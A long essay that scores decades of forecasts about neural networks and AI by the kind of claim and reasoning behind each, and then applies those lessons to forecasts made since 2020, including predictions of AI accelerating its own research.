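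Robotics gives some support to the idea that one network could be enough. In 2023 Google DeepMind took a transformer that had learned from text and images on the web and trained it to produce robot movements as if they were words. When told to pick up the extinct animal, a robot controlled by the resulting model, RT-2, chose a toy dinosaur. The model could use concepts it had learned from the web, but the web data taught it no movements beyond those in its robot demonstrations.

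### Penrose's argument about all computers

Penrose's objection applies to any computer program, including a neural network that runs on a computer. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), he based it on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose a program can prove everything about whole numbers that a mathematician can, and never proves anything false.
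2. Gödel showed how to construct a statement, G, that amounts to "This program never proves G."
3. If the program proved G, it would have proved something false. So it never proves G, and G is true.
4. The mathematician can follow this reasoning and see that G is true, so the program can't prove everything the mathematician can.

Penrose concluded that mathematical insight is not computation. He suggested that the brain exploits some undiscovered physics connecting quantum theory with gravity.

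The usual reply is that the mathematician knows G is true only by knowing that the program never proves anything false, which nobody could check for a program as complicated as a brain. The mathematician can prove only that G is true *if* the program never contradicts itself, and the program can generally prove that too. The physics also looks doubtful. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that the quantum states in question would last at most about 10⁻¹³ seconds in the brain, far too short to affect a neuron.

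The proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not refute Penrose's argument, which was about how people recognize truth. Given enough time, a program could find any proof in Lean by listing every possible one. But no computer could have reached a proof of 17 million lines that way. Finding it required choosing promising ideas, which is a large part of what mathematicians mean by insight, and Claude made some of those choices. The proof does refute the broader claim, which some readers may have taken from Penrose, that computers would be no use at the frontier of mathematics.

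### Tools, search and proof checkers

The AI systems of 2026 supplement their neural networks by writing out intermediate steps, searching the web, running programs and submitting proofs to checkers. These additions make a large difference.

In 2022 researchers at Google gave arithmetic word problems to PaLM, a language model with 540 billion weights. It solved 18 percent when it had to answer at once, and 57 percent when examples led it to write out its steps, with no change to the weights. Minsky had argued that a uniform network could not handle recursion, in which a procedure calls itself, without somewhere to keep unfinished work, but that enough short-term memory would solve the problem. Written steps provide that memory, and William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal have since proved that such steps greatly enlarge the class of problems a transformer can solve.

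Tools help in a different way. In 2023 Timo Schick and colleagues at Meta used a model with 6.7 billion weights to insert calls to a calculator, a search engine and other tools into ordinary text. They kept a call only if its result made the following words easier to predict, then trained the model on the text with the remaining calls. On one set of arithmetic problems the model scored 40 percent, compared with 14 percent for GPT-3, which is 26 times larger. It learned when to use a calculator without learning how one works, much as Minsky's agencies use one another.

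The 2017 Go program AlphaGo Zero shows how much search can add to a trained network. Its rating was 5,185 when it searched ahead and 3,055 when the same network chose moves without searching. Under the standard rating formula, a player that much weaker would win about one game in 210,000.

These results partly vindicate the pluralists, who were right that a network answering in a single pass would not be enough and that explicit symbols would remain useful. But Papert, Minsky and Brooks expected intelligence to need many mechanisms with different designs, each suited to its own kind of problem. In current systems, one network handles most of each task, including deciding when to use a tool, and it often writes the programs it runs. The additions, such as a scratchpad or a calculator, are also very general, unlike a separate agency for social motives.

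| Forecast | Kind of claim | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papert, 1988: AI will turn away from universal mechanisms | Method | Wrong |
| Papert, 1988: the differences between kinds of knowing will teach us more than what they share | Explanation | Undecided |
| Minsky, 1990: really hard problems take several different representations | Method | Partly right |
| Minsky, 1990: a new job generally requires a complete change of weights | Possibility | Wrong |
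| Minsky, 1990: uniform networks need added short-term memory for recursion | Method | Right |
| Minsky, 1990: uniform networks will fail at some larger scale, perhaps one too large to matter | Possibility | Too vague to score |
| Minsky, 1990: designers will rely on pre-programmed common sense | Method | Wrong |
| Brooks, 1988: researchers must unlock the processes of intelligence "one by one" | Method | Wrong |
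| Brooks, 1988: a constant flow of practical ideas over the following decades | Timing | Right |
| Lenat: hand-entered knowledge will let Cyc learn by reading from the mid-1990s | Timing | Wrong |
| Lenat, 1995: word statistics cannot settle what "they" refers to | Possibility | Wrong |
| Lenat, 1995: most applications will combine several sources, including neural networks and Cyc | Method | Partly right |
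| Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1988: symbolic representations will fail to capture common sense | Method | Right |
| Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1988: a network needs a humanlike body to learn humanlike associations from its own experience | Possibility | Undecided |
| Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1988: networks have "a very long way to go" | Timing | Too vague to score |
| Penrose, 1989: mathematical insight is not computation | Explanation | Undecided |

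### Evidence that would decide it

The most direct test is to remove one addition at a time and see whether performance drops less as networks improve. If it does, the addition was needed only temporarily. Mathematics contests offer one such comparison. In 2024 Google DeepMind's system solved four of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, using Lean and a separate geometry program with hand-written rules of deduction. A year later a version of its language model Gemini solved five of six in ordinary English, without a formal checker. It still used search, exploring many solutions in parallel.

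The evidence from chess is more ambiguous. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a transformer that played fast games at grandmaster level without looking ahead. But it had learned from positions scored by Stockfish, a program that looks ahead. A pluralist could fairly say that search was still necessary and had only moved from play to training. A better experiment would train a network without help from search at any stage and test whether it plays as well.

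Proof checkers may remain necessary however good networks become. A network's check of its own 17-million-line proof is weak evidence, because whatever caused a mistake may also keep the network from detecting it. Lean works in a completely different way and is unlikely to make the same mistake. This supports using more than one mechanism to establish results, even if one network could find them all.

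Minsky's theory might also be true of the inside of a single network. The groups of components that GPT-2 uses to find the name that appears only once in a sentence look rather like a small society of agents. Researchers could disable groups of components in a large model and record which abilities suffer. If each group affected only one ability, Minsky's account of how minds are organized would be right, except that people would not have to do the organizing.

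Housework would test the Dreyfus brothers' case for a more humanlike body. If a transformer had as much experience of handling objects as language models have of text, and still could not clear a table in an unfamiliar kitchen, their case would be much stronger. If it succeeded with wheels and a pair of metal grippers, little of their case would remain.

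## Which kinds of reasoning predicted well

People on both sides of the argument about neural networks made good and bad forecasts, so knowing which side won does not help much in forecasting. Sorting the forecasts by the reasoning behind them is more informative. Many authors combined several kinds of reasoning, so the table lists each forecast under the kind it relied on most.

| Forecast | Kind of claim | Kind of reasoning | Verdict in December 2026 |
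|---|---|---|---|
| Minsky and Papert, 1969: networks without hidden units cannot compute parity | Possibility | Proof | Right |
| Minsky and Papert, 1988: multilayer networks will be no better than perceptrons at connectedness | Possibility | Proof | Wrong |
| Smolensky, 1990: learning to represent language is not feasible "in the short term" | Timing | Present failures | Right |
| Pinker and Prince, 1988: other networks that link patterns of sound will fail on regular verbs | Method | Present failures | Partly right |
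| Minsky and Papert, 1988: researchers will have to combine small networks | Method | Present failures | Wrong |
| Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1988: symbolic representations will fail to capture common sense | Method | Principle | Right |
| Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988: gaps "should proliferate arbitrarily" | Possibility | Principle | Partly right |
| Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988: networks do not explain systematicity unless they implement a symbol system | Explanation | Principle | Undecided |
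| Lenat, 1995: word statistics cannot settle what "they" refers to | Possibility | Principle | Wrong |
| Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986: "no principled reasons" bar networks from higher thought | Possibility | The brain | Right |
| Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986: relaxation is "the dominant mode of computation" | Method | The brain | Wrong |
| Kurzweil, 1990: a computer beats the world chess champion by about 1998 | Timing | Measured trend | Right |
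| Moravec, 1998: 100 million MIPS for $1,000 "before 2030" | Timing | Measured trend | Right |
| Kurzweil, 1999: the brain's 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second for $1,000 by about 2020 | Timing | Measured trend | Wrong |
| Brooks, 1988: a constant flow of practical ideas over the following decades | Timing | Earlier booms | Right |
| Brooks, 1988: researchers must unlock the processes of intelligence "one by one" | Method | Earlier booms | Wrong |

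### Proofs and present failures

Proofs were completely reliable for the machines they covered but of little use for others. The 1969 theorem about parity will never need revising. But Minsky and Papert proved their results on connectedness only for perceptrons, and extending them to multilayer networks required a separate judgement, which was wrong.

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, discuss another argument of this sort against AI, which starts from a theorem that no intelligence can beat all others in every circumstance. Even if no program can do that, one could still outperform people in every situation that people will ever face. They recommend looking for the hidden assumption that connects the theorem to the world. The philosopher John Lucas, who made an early version of Penrose's argument from Gödel, assumed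 without saying so that a program on a real computer behaves like an ideal reasoner that instantly knows everything it could prove.

Assuming that networks would keep failing at the same things worked well for predictions a few years ahead and badly for predictions decades ahead. Smolensky limited his claim about language to the short term and was right, while Minsky and Papert set no such limit. Pinker and Prince did moderately well because they had found specific faults in a specific design and could reasonably expect the same faults in other networks with that design.

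The pseudonymous essayist gwern argues in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise* that a general method's present failures are an especially misleading guide to its future. When computers are weak and data is scarce, researchers can easily beat a general method with one that builds in what they already know about the task. The method that would gain most from bigger computers therefore looks worst at first, attracts little money, and accumulates failures that seem to justify the lack of funding. This fits the 1990s fairly well, although neural networks were already reading checks by then. But supporters of any failing method could say the same, and gwern concedes that connectionists had "no compelling arguments" at the time.

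### Principles and the brain

Arguments from principle were good at identifying real difficulties but bad at showing that nobody would overcome them. The best-studied example is *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, which Hubert Dreyfus wrote for the RAND Corporation in 1965. Armstrong and colleagues credit Dreyfus with seeing how much trouble ambiguity, context and unconscious recognition would cause the programs of the time. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed the history of AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, was also impressed.

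Armstrong and colleagues take Dreyfus to have said that digital computers were near their limits, which was wrong. Muehlhauser thinks Dreyfus used "digital computer" carelessly and meant only computers running symbolic programs, which would make him largely right. Fodor and Pylyshyn's sentence about gaps is similarly ambiguous, since it could be read as an objection to one technique or to every machine.

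The brain was good evidence that an artificial neural network could think, since anyone who denies this has to explain what is special about neurons. It was poor evidence about which methods would work. Rumelhart and McClelland chose well with parallelism and gradual learning, but badly with shallow networks and relaxation, in which a network settles into a stable state.

To predict a date by comparing computers with the brain, a forecaster had to estimate how much computing the brain does. Moravec's 1988 estimate and Kurzweil's 1999 estimate differ by a factor of 2,000.

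### Trends and earlier booms

Extrapolation worked best when it forecast the same quantity that the trend measured, as in Kurzweil's forecast about chess and Moravec's about the price of computing. Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power and Moravec's guesses about what cheap computing would do for robots caused more error in their forecasts than any mistake in the trends.

In a 2022 review of well-known futurists, the programmer Dan Luu found the same weakness in other fields. Patrick Dixon, for example, was roughly right that telephone lines would get cheaper, but wrong that homes would therefore have many of them.

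Some trends deserve more trust than others. Armstrong and colleagues suggest testing a trend by asking whether it would still have held if history had gone slightly differently. The falling price of computing passes this test because it survived several changes of technology, and it is hard to name an event short of a collapse of industrial society that would have stopped it. Kurzweil's "Law of Accelerating Returns" fails because it was meant to cover biological evolution as well as computers, and a meteor could have shifted evolution's dates by millions of years.

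Forecasters who compared neural networks with earlier booms correctly predicted disappointment and the slow arrival of useful products. They misjudged the method itself, because a history of failures doesn't show why the attempts failed. Dreyfus had used the same reasoning in 1965, when he pointed to a pattern of early success, lofty claims and unexpected difficulty, and the next decade proved him right.

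It also matters which booms people compare. Muehlhauser found that hype about general intelligence peaked between 1956 and 1973, while the boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems. In the collection of forecasts he examined, only three individual predictions of roughly human-level AI date from 1971 to 1992, two by Moravec and one by Waltz. Someone who dismissed predictions of general intelligence in 1988 as the usual hype was mostly remembering promises from the 1960s. AI researchers had also learned from those promises, and in 1984 they introduced the term "AI winter" to warn one another against overselling.

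### Rival methods under the same rules

This record suggests two rules. A failure shouldn't be treated as permanent if more computing or data might fix it, and methods are worth backing if their results improve measurably as computing gets cheaper. The brain is also a reason to think success is possible, so the case for networks looks strong. But the rules are useful only if they would also have excluded some methods.

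Genetic algorithms are the hardest test of arguments from existence proofs and from the benefits of more hardware, because both apply to them. A genetic algorithm scores a population of candidate solutions, then creates the next generation by combining the best ones and adding random changes. Evolution produced brains, which shows that a similar process can work. The candidates can run on separate processors, so more hardware helps.

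John Koza of Stanford University used this approach to evolve computer programs, and in 2003 he and his colleagues reported a measured trend over 15 years of the work. As computer time grew in five steps of about tenfold each, the results improved from toy problems to electrical circuits that did the same job as patented inventions. Connectionists had nothing quite like this. Gwern could not remember any performance graphs for networks and asks which graph people should have believed. The 1993 Bell Labs learning curves partly answer that question, but they measured the effect of more data on one task and did not test more computing across many tasks.

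Anyone applying the two rules would therefore have expected at least as much from genetic algorithms as from neural networks. Genetic algorithms have since proved useful in engineering design, and in 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve used evolutionary search to improve programs that a language model had written. They have not produced anything like general intelligence by themselves.

In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers that would run symbolic rules on massively parallel hardware. It aimed for 100 million to a billion logical inferences a second, compared with roughly 100,000 on an ordinary workstation. Faster hardware would let such a machine reach its conclusions sooner, but people still had to write the rules, and their labour wasn't getting cheaper.

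Faster computers don't help much with searching through possibilities either. If every step of a proof offers ten choices, a thousand times as much computing extends an exhaustive search by only three steps. Chess was an exception, because looking a few more moves ahead made a program much stronger. Someone applying the rules would have been right to favor chess programs, but would not have learned from them that the method would stay mostly confined to games.

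| Method | Existence proof | Results had improved with computing or data | Learns without hand-written knowledge | Cost of learning at large sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | The brain | Yes, on small tasks | Yes | Unclear in 1989 |
| Genetic algorithms | Evolution | Yes | Yes | Probably high |
| Parallel symbolic machines | Disputed | Mainly in games | No | Limited by human labour |
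| Support vector machines | None | Yes | Yes | High for very large data sets |

The last column does separate networks from genetic algorithms. Backpropagation calculates every weight's effect on the error at once, whereas each trial in an evolutionary search shows only how well that candidate did. In the 1970s the engineer Ingo Rechenberg showed that, even on a simple bowl-shaped surface, the number of trials grows in proportion to the number of values to tune. That would be an enormous disadvantage for a network the size of GPT-3. Support vector machines are limited instead by the number of examples, because their usual training methods compare examples in pairs. A set of 60,000 digits has about 1.8 billion pairs, and ImageNet's 1.4 million contest photographs have nearly a trillion.

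A third rule, that the computation needed for learning must stay manageable as the system grows, comes to mind largely because we know which method won. Given Hinton's own estimate of training time in 1989, networks would not clearly have met it.

Somebody who applied these rules around 1990 would probably have rejected hand-built symbolic systems as a route to general intelligence, and put neural networks on a short list with genetic algorithms and perhaps some statistical methods. That would have been an achievement when many people still favoured symbolic AI, but it falls well short of predicting that networks would win.

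### What studies of forecasters found

Armstrong and colleagues used a database of 257 AI predictions from 1950 to 2012, 95 of which gave dates for AI comparable to human intelligence. Among dates up to 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for everyone else. More than a third of all the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made.

Psychological research finds that experts judge well mainly when a task repeats, divides into parts and gives quick feedback. Predicting when AI will arrive usually has none of these features. Dates from the 1980s and 1990s that rest only on an expert's feel for the field therefore deserve little weight. Moravec's and Waltz's dates were not especially accurate, but both men showed their arithmetic, so readers can find the step that went wrong.

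Armstrong and colleagues also distinguish progress by "grind", which can be achieved with enough resources, from progress by insight, which nobody can schedule. Their example of insight is the Riemann hypothesis. The November 2026 proof blurs this distinction, because part of the insight came from a network whose abilities were largely due to more computing power.

*Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) describes the largest study of expert forecasting, by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Some 280 economists, political scientists, journalists and others made about 28,000 predictions about subjects such as inflation, elections and wars. The average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a simple formula that predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models did better than all of the experts. This supports preferring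 a measured trend to an expert's opinion, although the questions were about politics and economics, not technology.

Tetlock also divided the experts into "hedgehogs", who confidently applied one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who drew on many sources and often said "however". The foxes predicted better. *Expert Political Judgment* reports that they also changed their minds more readily when they were wrong, moving their beliefs 59 percent as far as they should have, compared with 19 percent for hedgehogs.

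Tetlock's foxes and hedgehogs differ in how they treat evidence, not in how many parts their theories have. Minsky expected a mind to need many mechanisms, but he could be as confident as any hedgehog. The connectionists had one big idea, and their success does not make them foxes. Smolensky is probably the closest to a fox here, because he attached a degree of confidence to each expectation. Only one of his eight scored claims was wrong, though two were too vague to score.

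For longer periods, the best evidence comes from Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. They scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on changes to national borders. They also found that accuracy fell faster over time on subjects where specialists had no short-run advantage. Success at five-year forecasts may therefore be the best available sign that an expert can forecast 25 years ahead, but hardly anyone in the neural network debate made enough short-range forecasts to allow this check.

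### Two opposite reviews of futurists

In 2022 two reviewers reached nearly opposite conclusions about people who predict technology decades ahead. For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky had the research group Arb collect predictions from the non-fiction of three science fiction writers. He chose them because they were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions. Excluding ambiguous cases and near misses, Isaac Asimov was right on 44 percent of predictions looking about 30 years ahead or more, Arthur C. Clarke on 47 percent and Robert Heinlein on 32 percent. On the more difficult predictions, Asimov and Clarke did slightly better, but Heinlein got only one out of 17 right.

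Luu started from Wikipedia's list of futurists and scored those who had made enough clear predictions. None was right more than 10 percent of the time. Most relied on one big idea, such as endless exponential growth, and knew little about the subjects they applied it to. Luu contrasts them with people in the software industry, such as the programmer Steve Yegge, who got about half of nine predictions he made in 2004 right. Luu admits choosing these better forecasters from memory, which could bias the comparison.

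Part of the disagreement is about scoring. Luu counts near misses as misses and would have excluded some forecasts that Arb counted as successes, including a passage that only asks questions about computers in professional sports. Of the 81 forecasts from the neural network debate scored so far, 21 were right, 13 were partly right, 27 were wrong, and 20 are undecided or too vague to judge. That is 44 percent right by Karnofsky's method, but 34 percent if partly right forecasts count as wrong.

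Luu emphasizes knowledge of the subject, which may be necessary for a good technical forecast, but it explains less here because the debate was mostly between experts. Minsky, Pinker and Vapnik knew their subjects as well as anyone and still made serious errors.

### Small numbers and selective memory

Two of the three trend forecasts in the opening table were right. Even if the three were a random sample of independent forecasts, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate would run from 9 to 99 percent. Adding the other scored forecasts helps less than it would if they were all independent, because 44 of the 81 come from five people or pairs: Minsky (with or without Papert), Rumelhart and McClelland, Moravec, Smolensky, and Fodor and Pylyshyn.

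Forecasters also influenced one another. Muehlhauser looked at 65 dated AI forecasts and found that about 70 percent came from three groups. One consisted of 18 forecasts from a close circle of futurists who had met on mailing lists in the 1990s. For n forecasts whose errors have an average correlation of r, the equivalent number of independent forecasts is roughly

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

If the average correlation between pairs of those 18 forecasts (r) were 0.5, together they would provide about as much evidence as two independent forecasts. The connectionists' forecasts may also be correlated, because they wrote chapters for the same books. So may those of Moravec, Kurzweil, Vinge and Bostrom, who all relied on the falling price of computing.

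Successful predictions are easier to remember than failures, especially for the person who made them. As Luu points out, someone who makes 500 predictions and gets 4 percent right still has 20 successes to advertise. Assessments of Kurzweil's record have used different lists of predictions and different standards, and their results vary widely. A review he commissioned found 127 of 147 predictions right, or 86 percent. Armstrong and colleagues asked nine volunteers to judge 172 statements about 2009 from his 1999 book, and 42 percent of their assessments were "true" or "weakly true". Luu checked a list of Kurzweil's predictions on Wikipedia and found 7 percent right.

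The forecasts in the neural network debate have been selected in a similar way. People still read *Parallel Distributed Processing* and *Perceptrons* partly because neural networks became important. If genetic algorithms had become important instead, historians would be studying Koza's predictions, and some minor remark about evolution would look like foresight.

Vague wording also protects forecasters. Eight of the 81 forecasts are too vague to score, so they can't be marked wrong, as more precise forecasts might have been. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* gives the example of a 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, which didn't specify what counted as reliable. It also notes that long-range forecasts seldom come with stated confidence or a simple baseline for comparison. Nobody recorded what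 an ordinary computer scientist of 1988 would have said about each of the 81 claims, so we can't tell how many of the correct ones were easy.

Hindsight makes it hard to judge which reasoning was good at the time. The scientists who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field, were the leading experts of the day and had broken the problem into sensible parts. Armstrong and colleagues think their optimism would have seemed the most reliable estimate available, though it turned out to be badly wrong. Dreyfus, an outsider with no relevant training, made much better predictions. Muehlhauser guesses that 40 hours of study in the 1960s would have been enough to persuade someone to side with the sceptics, but admits that nobody who knows what happened next can be sure.

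### Scoring in 1970, 2000 and 2026

In 1970, the optimists' predictions would have looked bad. Herbert Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and none was. The mathematician I. J. Good had guessed in 1962 that machines would match and then surpass human intelligence by 1978, but by 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years. Dreyfus's comparison with earlier disappointments and Minsky and Papert's proofs both looked excellent.

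By 2000 the ranking would have changed only a little. Kurzweil had been right about chess, but the main dates Moravec and Vinge had predicted were still far off. A great deal of research inspired by the brain had not produced general intelligence. Predicting that current failures would continue looked like sound judgement, and Brooks's expectation of progress "one by one" seemed to describe the field. The long-range claims about methods that seemed most accurate in 2000 look the least accurate in 2026.

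Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made a forecast in 1963 that holds up at all three dates. He called the simulation of networks of neurons an important line of research "with a long-range future", but did not expect anything spectacular from it within "the next decade or two" unless there was a breakthrough in understanding the brain. He was right about both the following 20 years and the long run because he judged them separately.

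The most ambitious trend forecasts, by Moravec, Vinge and Bostrom, are still open in 2026, with final dates between 2028 and about 2033. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), gwern judged that projections like Moravec's, which put the first systems approaching human ability in the 2020s, were "holding up". If the open forecasts prove right, extrapolating the price of computing will look like by far the best method of the period, but otherwise it will have worked for little besides hardware.

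## Judging forecasts made today

People who have to act on a forecast made in 2026 can't wait decades to see how it turns out. The old debate about neural networks suggests five things they can ask in the meantime:

1. What kind of claim is it? Moravec was right about the price of computing and wrong about universal robots, because the two predictions needed different evidence.
2. If it is an objection, at what size or on which task should the failure appear? Minsky and Papert named connectedness, which researchers could test. "Low order in some appropriate sense" gave them nothing definite to test.
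3. Has anyone tested it there? Experiments on XOR revealed little about networks with billions of weights.
4. Does the argument concern what a system will do, or what it would explain? As Goodale and Mascarenhas point out, a network that generalized perfectly would still leave Fodor and Pylyshyn's question open.
5. If there is a date, does it rest on a measured trend, and what connects that trend to the ability in question? For chess, Kurzweil had a trend in the ability itself.

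### How forecasts since 2020 have fared

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict scores on several AI tests. At the time, the best network solved about 7 percent of MATH, a set of competition problems. The forecasters expected 12.7 percent by June 2022. Google's Minerva reached 50.3 percent that month, nearly the level the forecasters had expected for 2025. They overestimated progress on one test, of whether networks can resist deliberately misleading images.

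In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier tournaments, how likely an AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The specialists put the chance at 8.6 percent and the superforecasters at 2.3 percent, but an AI reached that standard in July 2025.

Katja Grace and colleagues have surveyed AI researchers about when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. The middle estimate moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 a year later. But respondents in the 2023 survey gave a middle estimate of 2116 for when all occupations would be fully automatable. The two questions are close in meaning, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

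Forecasters who expected very rapid progress made the opposite mistake in 2025. That April the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own predictions and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. By July 2026 they thought the figure was closer to 75 percent. For example, they had predicted a top score of 85 percent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best result was 74.5 percent. Respondents to a separate forecasting survey were also too optimistic about that test, but they underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

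*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes a similar disappointment. Greenblatt had found the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling, but by August the pace was only about 50 percent above the historical rate. Then in 2026 forecasts underestimated progress. In August the AI Futures Project's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 in November, a speedup the group now believes occurred.

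| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's forecasters, 2021: MATH score by June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Too slow |
| Superforecasters, 2022: Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% chance | Happened | Too slow |
| AI specialists, 2022: Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% chance | Happened | Too slow |
| Survey for 2025: SWE-bench Verified at the end of the year | 88% | 81% | Too fast |
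| Survey for 2025: revenue of leading AI companies | About half the actual figure | About twice the forecast | Too slow |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025: measurable progress in 2025 | Full pace | About 65% of that pace, later revised to 75% | Too fast |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026: a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI by November | Under 4% chance | Probably happened | Too slow |

Most of these errors came from expecting slower progress than occurred, especially among people who weren't already committed to the idea of rapid change. In his 2025 commentary, Brooks cites Amara's Law, which holds that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Forecasters underestimated even short-run progress on MATH and the Olympiad. But those are tests of ability, and Amara's Law is about effects, which usually take longer to appear.

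### LeCun on language models

Yann LeCun, whose document reader was one of the successes of the 1990s, still supports neural networks but doubts that language models will lead to human-level intelligence. Language Log's *Chomsky and the origins of AI research* (2026) quotes a *Financial Times* interview from January 2026, just after he left Meta to launch a start-up, in which he said, "Intelligence really is about learning." He objects to learning mainly from text, and would rather train networks on video and other sensory data to predict what will happen in the world, without predicting every pixel.

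This is a method claim, and LeCun gave it a deadline at Davos in January 2025, when he said that within five years "nobody in their right mind" would use language models as the central component of an AI system. The wording closely resembles that of a bet Vapnik made in 1995 and lost, which LeCun witnessed. LeCun's forecast is undecided because its deadline is January 2030.

An earlier, more specific prediction of his failed. In 2022 he said that not even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would learn that pushing a table also moves an object resting on it. The claim was easy to test because he had named both a size and a task. By the following year, language models were answering such questions correctly.

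He also has a mathematical argument. If each piece of text a model produces has a probability e of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, an answer of n pieces is right with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ.

With e at 1 percent and n at 1,000, that is about 1 in 23,000. So longer tasks should quickly become impossible.

The argument assumes that the model cannot recover from a mistake. To have even odds of writing 17 million lines of Lean without an error, a model would have to average less than one mistake in about 24 million lines. Claude did not need such accuracy for the Riemann hypothesis, because it could retry whatever Lean rejected. The formula is therefore wrong about tasks with a reliable check, though it may still describe tasks where errors are hard to spot.

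LeCun's argument about data is harder to dismiss. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry roughly two million bytes a second, the child has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes, as much as all the text used to train a large language model. Much of what a child sees is repetitive, so bytes are a poor measure of what there is to learn. But household robots have progressed slowly, as one would expect if text leaves out much about the physical world.

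The hardest part of scoring LeCun's forecast will be deciding what counts as a language model. The leading models already accept images, and their makers train them further by trial and error. If the best system of 2030 is a transformer trained on text and a great deal of video, LeCun and his opponents could both claim to have been right. He could prevent this by saying now whether he would count such a system as a language model.

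### Institutions as the limit on speed

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they think the pace of that transformation will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on what AI can do. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety, so somebody would have to redesign the trials before patients benefit much.

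Narayanan and Kapoor first set out this view in April 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet. The thesis does not claim that AI will stop improving, though it is easy to read that way, so the quality of a new model is not evidence for or against it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warned that readers who came round to the thesis because GPT-5 disappointed them had possibly misunderstood it.

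Factories took about 40 years to get most of the benefit from electric motors, which supports the thesis that institutions will slow the adoption of AI. But the thesis is too vague to score, because it has no date or quantity attached and people can blame institutions for almost any delay. A version that could be scored would state how long after AI meets the professional standard in some occupation most employers will rely on it.

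They make a much more precise claim about ability, that there is "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. They say where AI should fail, and they have tested it there by having leading AI agents write research papers, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has found something similar, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

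These results are good evidence of a chasm, but a single round of tests can't show that it is growing. Kapoor and his colleagues plan to repeat the tests regularly with newer models, which is the right way to find out whether it is. Like earlier forecasts based on present failures, this claim deserves more trust for 2027 than for 2040.

The argument about institutions is weakest for the AI companies themselves. A company that automates its own research needs no clinical trials or new customers, and its staff already use the tools. If AI starts to improve itself there, its capabilities could advance a long way before outside institutions have much influence.

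### A superhuman researcher in 2027

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as the point at which an AI company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

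This timing claim is defined reasonably clearly and rests mainly on a measurement. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration came from AI. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is about 80 percent of a doubling when speed-ups multiply (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). The ends of METR's range would give factors of 1.2 and 2.4, which imply quite different futures.

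Outsiders cannot check the estimate the way they could check Moravec's arithmetic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

From there the group extrapolates in several ways. Extending the recent rate of progress gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's own figures for how much research it has automated gives late 2027, and extending employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. The methods share much of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be. If five such methods had errors with an average correlation of 0.8, together they would provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones.

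The group's main model also gives an early date, February 2027, when they keep only the runs that match METR's estimate. But in August the same model gave such an acceleration a very low probability. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge this and have not worked out what went wrong. Such a large surprise is a reason to expect AI sooner, but also to trust the model less.

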